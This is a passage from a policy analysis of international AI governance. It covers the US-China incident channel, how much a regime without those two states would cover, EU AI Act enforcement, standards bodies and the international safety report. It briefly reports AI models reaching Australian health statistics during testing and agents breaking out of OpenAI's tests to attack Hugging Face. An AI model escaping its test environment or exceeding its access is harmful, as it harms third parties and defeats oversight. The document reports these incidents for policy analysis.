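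Washington has also conceded very little. It kept chip controls out of the proposal in September and tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, even restricting Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS criticises Beijing for not publicly stating clear aims for the dialogue and for letting the Americans propose many of the topics.

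So far, however, the United States has secured only a promise to talk and a promise to warn. Neither obliges a developer to do anything, so the deal has almost no strictness, and its 90% coverage therefore adds little. Bilateral deals do require less of the United States than the forums would, but it is unproven that they deliver the benefits of cooperation. A working alert system could still be very valuable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with technical information that gives away no secrets, though he warned that distrust could hold it back.

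An arrangement that took so little to set up may also be easy to abandon. The first AI session was part of trade talks, and the two countries' tariff truce expires in January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Beijing has cut off unrelated talks before, suspending discussions on climate change and several military contacts in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The UN's scientific panel is much weaker than a working agreement between the two frontier AI states, but a dispute over Taiwan would not stop it from publishing its next report.

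### Countries without a line to either capital

The alert channel connects only Washington and Beijing, but an AI incident can do damage anywhere. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into Australia's health statistics during an internal training and testing exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The September agreement might have required Washington to warn Beijing about such an incident, but it would not have required a warning to Canberra.

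Swedish monitoring stations detected radiation from Chernobyl in April 1986, before Moscow had said anything publicly. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any state that an accident may physically affect. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a hotline and an agreement to report weapons accidents to each other, but both signed the convention, which also covered neighbouring countries that had no part in those arrangements.

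An ally like Australia would probably hear from Washington anyway. Poorer countries with fewer diplomatic and technical contacts are more exposed and have no formal way to ask for information or help. They would still benefit if the dialogue led American and Chinese companies to test their models more carefully. The criticism that bilateral deals exclude the victims is therefore fair about warnings, compensation and a voice in the rules, but less so about prevention.

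Critics also argue, on weaker evidence, that these deals leave China to write the general rules. WAICO has 29 signatories but has not yet shown that it can write rules that countries outside it would follow. China proposed it in July 2025, two months before the United States stayed away from the UN dialogue's launch meeting, so the US absence did not prompt the proposal, though it may have helped with recruitment. Landau took WAICO seriously enough to attack it by name a month before the signing.

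Trump and Xi agreed in the spring to resume the dialogue, before anyone signed the WAICO agreement. That timing weakens the claim, made by Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times, that Washington sought the September talks because WAICO had given Beijing the upper hand.

China's clearest advantage is that it takes part in every forum open to it. It talks to the United States as an equal, leads its own organisation and presses for access to AI at the UN, and none of these prevents the others. The United States has its own partners and the same direct channel with China, but it sends junior officials to the UN dialogue, where most of the countries that have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO still negotiate.

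## What AI safety rules need from a leading state, and how they reach it anyway

The channel between Washington and Beijing and the clubs each has founded give other governments little say over how frontier developers work. Some of those governments want to go ahead without the United States and China. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), twenty countries had joined Finland and Norway's call for an international body to monitor AI safety by October 2026, and the EU had backed it. The body would have to monitor American and Chinese companies without either country's government as a member.

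### How much a regime would miss

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains two rough measures of what such a regime would cover. The first is computing power, with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. The second is the number of "notable" AI models from 2025, of which 59 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The table shows the coverage calculated from these figures.

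| States outside the regime | Computing power covered | Notable models covered |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 67% |
| United States | 25% | 45% |
| Both | 10% | 12% |

In the seven-state model, the other states could do better alone only if the leading state held less than half of the regulated activity. The United States holds more than half on both measures, though only just on the second. Counting models overstates the rest of the world's importance, because a small specialised model counts as much as a frontier one. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

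Computing power is an imperfect measure too. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the panel's figures for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements and other public sources up to early 2025. They estimate that their list includes only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, although they think the split between countries is broadly right. They also found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. At that rate, the largest machine of December 2026 would be about five times as powerful as the largest in March 2025, so the shares could have changed considerably.

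A machine's location does not show who uses it, either. A French company can rent computers in Texas, and an American company can train a model in Norway. Computing power is also a poor guide to what happens to a model after its release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people elsewhere can run it and remove its safeguards with far less computing power than it took to train.

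Other countries have a stronger position earlier in the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from one chip manufacturer in Taiwan. That manufacturer relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply developers that ignored a safety rule, but both depend heavily on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to try this against American companies.

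### What outsiders can get without Washington

A monitoring body would need to test models before release, learn about incidents, employ people who understand the tests, and check what large data centres are used for. It could do some of this without the American government.

Companies decide who may test their unreleased models. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some newer methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but they require companies to give outside testers unusually deep access. Companies could give a foreign institute such access without involving Washington. The American government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements with companies. Tanner and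 colleagues report that it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

But Washington can overrule the companies. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for almost three weeks. Participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, now wanted reassurance that they would keep access to frontier models. A foreign testing programme does not need the American government's help, but it could hardly continue if Washington opposed it.

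Incident reports are easier to get. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for public reporting on four categories of risk, and California and New York have worked together on defining an incident. European law also requires reports. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases of AI incidents, though these cannot include incidents that companies have kept secret. Congress could override the state laws, but until it does, other countries can learn a good deal from California's reports that the US federal government has not agreed to share.

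Testing expertise is scarce, but the people who have it can move. The UN panel found that most governments, including many in rich countries, cannot assess frontier models themselves, and that AI companies design most of the tests for their own products. A well-funded institute can hire people from those companies without asking their government. The main exception is testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is classified.

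A monitoring body would depend on the American government most for checks at data centres. Large data centres use so much power that outsiders can see they exist. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If past trends continue, the leading one in 2030 will need about 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. But Pilz and colleagues, working from public sources, still missed at least four-fifths of world capacity, so such sources are a poor substitute for a declaration by the owner.

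Satellite pictures also cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Finding out would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, and the American government could forbid both even if the owner agreed. The nuclear weapons ban has the same weakness, because the states that know most about dismantling warheads stayed away from the talks. Companies may spread training over several sites to get enough electricity, which would make a limit on any one site easier to evade.

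### Rules attached to the European market

A regime without the United States and China covers only 10% of computing power if its rules stop at its members' borders. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, reaches further because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. These companies must document their models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

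The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has a legal right to the access that other foreign testers have to request.

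The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it things about American companies that neither the companies nor their government would volunteer.

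Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but so far none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, having called the code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and prove their compliance some other way.

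The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signing was voluntary, but the accusation had some merit because companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works on how to apply the code. This gives American companies a say in a foreign rule even though their government has no say in it.

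The European route is weakest for models that a company never sells. OpenAI says an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume such models are outside the EU's AI Act. But the Act generally exempts testing before release, and according to Uuk's summary of a New York Times investigation, the attack fell in a murky area for enforcement. A developer could also keep its most capable model out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one. The EU could then act only against the products the company still sold in Europe.

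### Standards and company delegations

Technical standards turn the Act's general duties into instructions that engineers can follow. A company that meets an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, approved the first standard from their joint AI committee in the summer of 2026. American companies can take part through European subsidiaries, which may join the national bodies that vote on the standards, but the American government has no vote.

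These standards can affect products sold elsewhere. Companies tend to follow European rules worldwide when running two versions of a product would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The effect should be stronger for safety tests, which a developer runs on the model itself, than for labels on AI-generated images, which it can switch off outside Europe. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, which would weaken the effect.

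Companies also attend political meetings at which their government resists common rules. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French developer Mistral to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where they met the leaders over a working lunch. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, so a forum that hears from them gets much of the technical knowledge it needs.

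A company can promise only its own good conduct, however, and it will be tempted to break the promise if a competitor has made none. Its government could bind all the companies in its country. Company delegations may also gain influence when American officials stay away. Rule-makers then hear what the industry considers feasible without hearing from the American agency that has tested the same models and might disagree.

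### A safety report without American backing

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but that the experts had full discretion over the content.

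The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed. Its reasons remain unclear. China, Britain and the EU did back it. The US refusal probably had little effect on the findings, since governments did not control the text and American officials had already given their comments. But the report's influence depends on broad acceptance, and it lost its most important backer.

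The reports can still influence rules in a state that stays out. Tanner and colleagues note that the incident-reporting provisions in California's SB 53 draw partly on the international safety report. This influence matters more than a mention in a UN resolution because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California. But the law dates from September 2025, so it must have drawn on the first edition, which the United States supported. It is too early to know whether an edition without American backing will have the same effect on American law.

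Participants in the same discussion said that the reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The United Nations panel also cites the 2026 edition for its finding about developer goodwill. Washington cannot stop legislators and other experts from using a scientific report that it refuses to endorse.

### The testing network drops "safety" from its name

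The United States has remained in the international network of government testing institutes, which it helped found and initially chaired. The other members in December 2025 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). That month, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator.

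The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the name of the American institute six months earlier. But Britain had dropped the word from its own institute's name that February, so American pressure is not the only plausible explanation. If the members did choose the name to keep Washington in the network, they conceded little, because the work on testing continued.

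The network has since agreed on a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests, in which software runs a model through many tasks and scores the results. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members also met in Seoul to continue the work, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The US administration voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, but it evidently accepts international work on AI that concerns methods and imposes no duties.

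Such methods could reach American developers without a treaty. If CAISI uses the agreed practices under its arrangements with the five companies, their models will be tested with methods that nine countries and the EU helped design. But CAISI's position is uncertain. President Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge and left NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing directly, and that it is unclear whether the new access will be connected to CAISI's evaluations.

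### American pressure on European rules

Washington can also try to weaken foreign rules before they affect its companies. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules will apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

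The delay looks partly like defensive weakening. The New York Times investigation found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and that the Commission's leaders were unsure about regulating further because it could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. But the EU also had a practical reason to wait. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's proposal tied the delay to whether the technical standards were ready.

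The postponement did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier safety. The same amendments also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. If American pressure contributed to the delay, it did not reduce the duties on American frontier developers.

Pressure could still affect how strictly the office enforces those duties. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Officials who take that threat seriously can send more letters and impose fewer fines without any change to the law.

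Outsiders would struggle to tell such restraint from a lack of staff. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has promised to keep enforcing the rules and seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. A large fine on an American developer would test that promise much more than requests for information do.

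The United States could apply this kind of pressure, including tariff threats, while taking full part in every UN meeting, as it did when it threatened governments over shipping emissions while attending the talks. The EU would have written the AI Act whatever the United States did at the UN, so the Act is evidence of how rules reach a state that did not write them, but not of what a state loses by boycotting a forum.

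### Where the historical comparisons break down

AI changes much faster than anything the earlier treaties regulated. The Kyoto Protocol took almost four years to come into effect after the United States rejected it. In that time, even at the slower of the rates the UN panel found, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow about a hundredfold. Members of an AI agreement therefore cannot wait as long for an absent state as the seabed negotiators did. But the absent state may lose less by missing one meeting, because the members will soon have to revise what they agreed. It has more to lose by missing the meetings that create definitions and institutions, which are likely to last longer than specific limits.

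Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas Kyoto had to change how whole economies used energy. The European code's safety chapter also came to cover most frontier development outside China once just four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, accepted it. Few treaties have been able to bypass an absent government so easily. This concentration also makes the arrangement fragile, because all four companies are American and a single order from Washington could stop them from giving foreigners access to their models.

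AI failures may also harm the state that stays out. The United States suffered little from remaining outside the landmine treaty, since most of the mines lay in other countries. But the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, another American company. This gives the US government its own reasons to want testing and incident reports, whatever it thinks of the UN. The harm climate change does to Americans did not keep the United States in the Kyoto Protocol, but an attack by an AI agent is much easier to trace to a particular developer and can do its damage within days.

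Fear of such an attack could lead the United States to adopt domestic rules similar to the international ones it rejects. Other countries would benefit if American developers became more careful. But those countries would have no say in which risks the rules covered, and Washington would have little reason to spend money on dangers that mainly threaten people elsewhere, such as mobile payment fraud in African languages.
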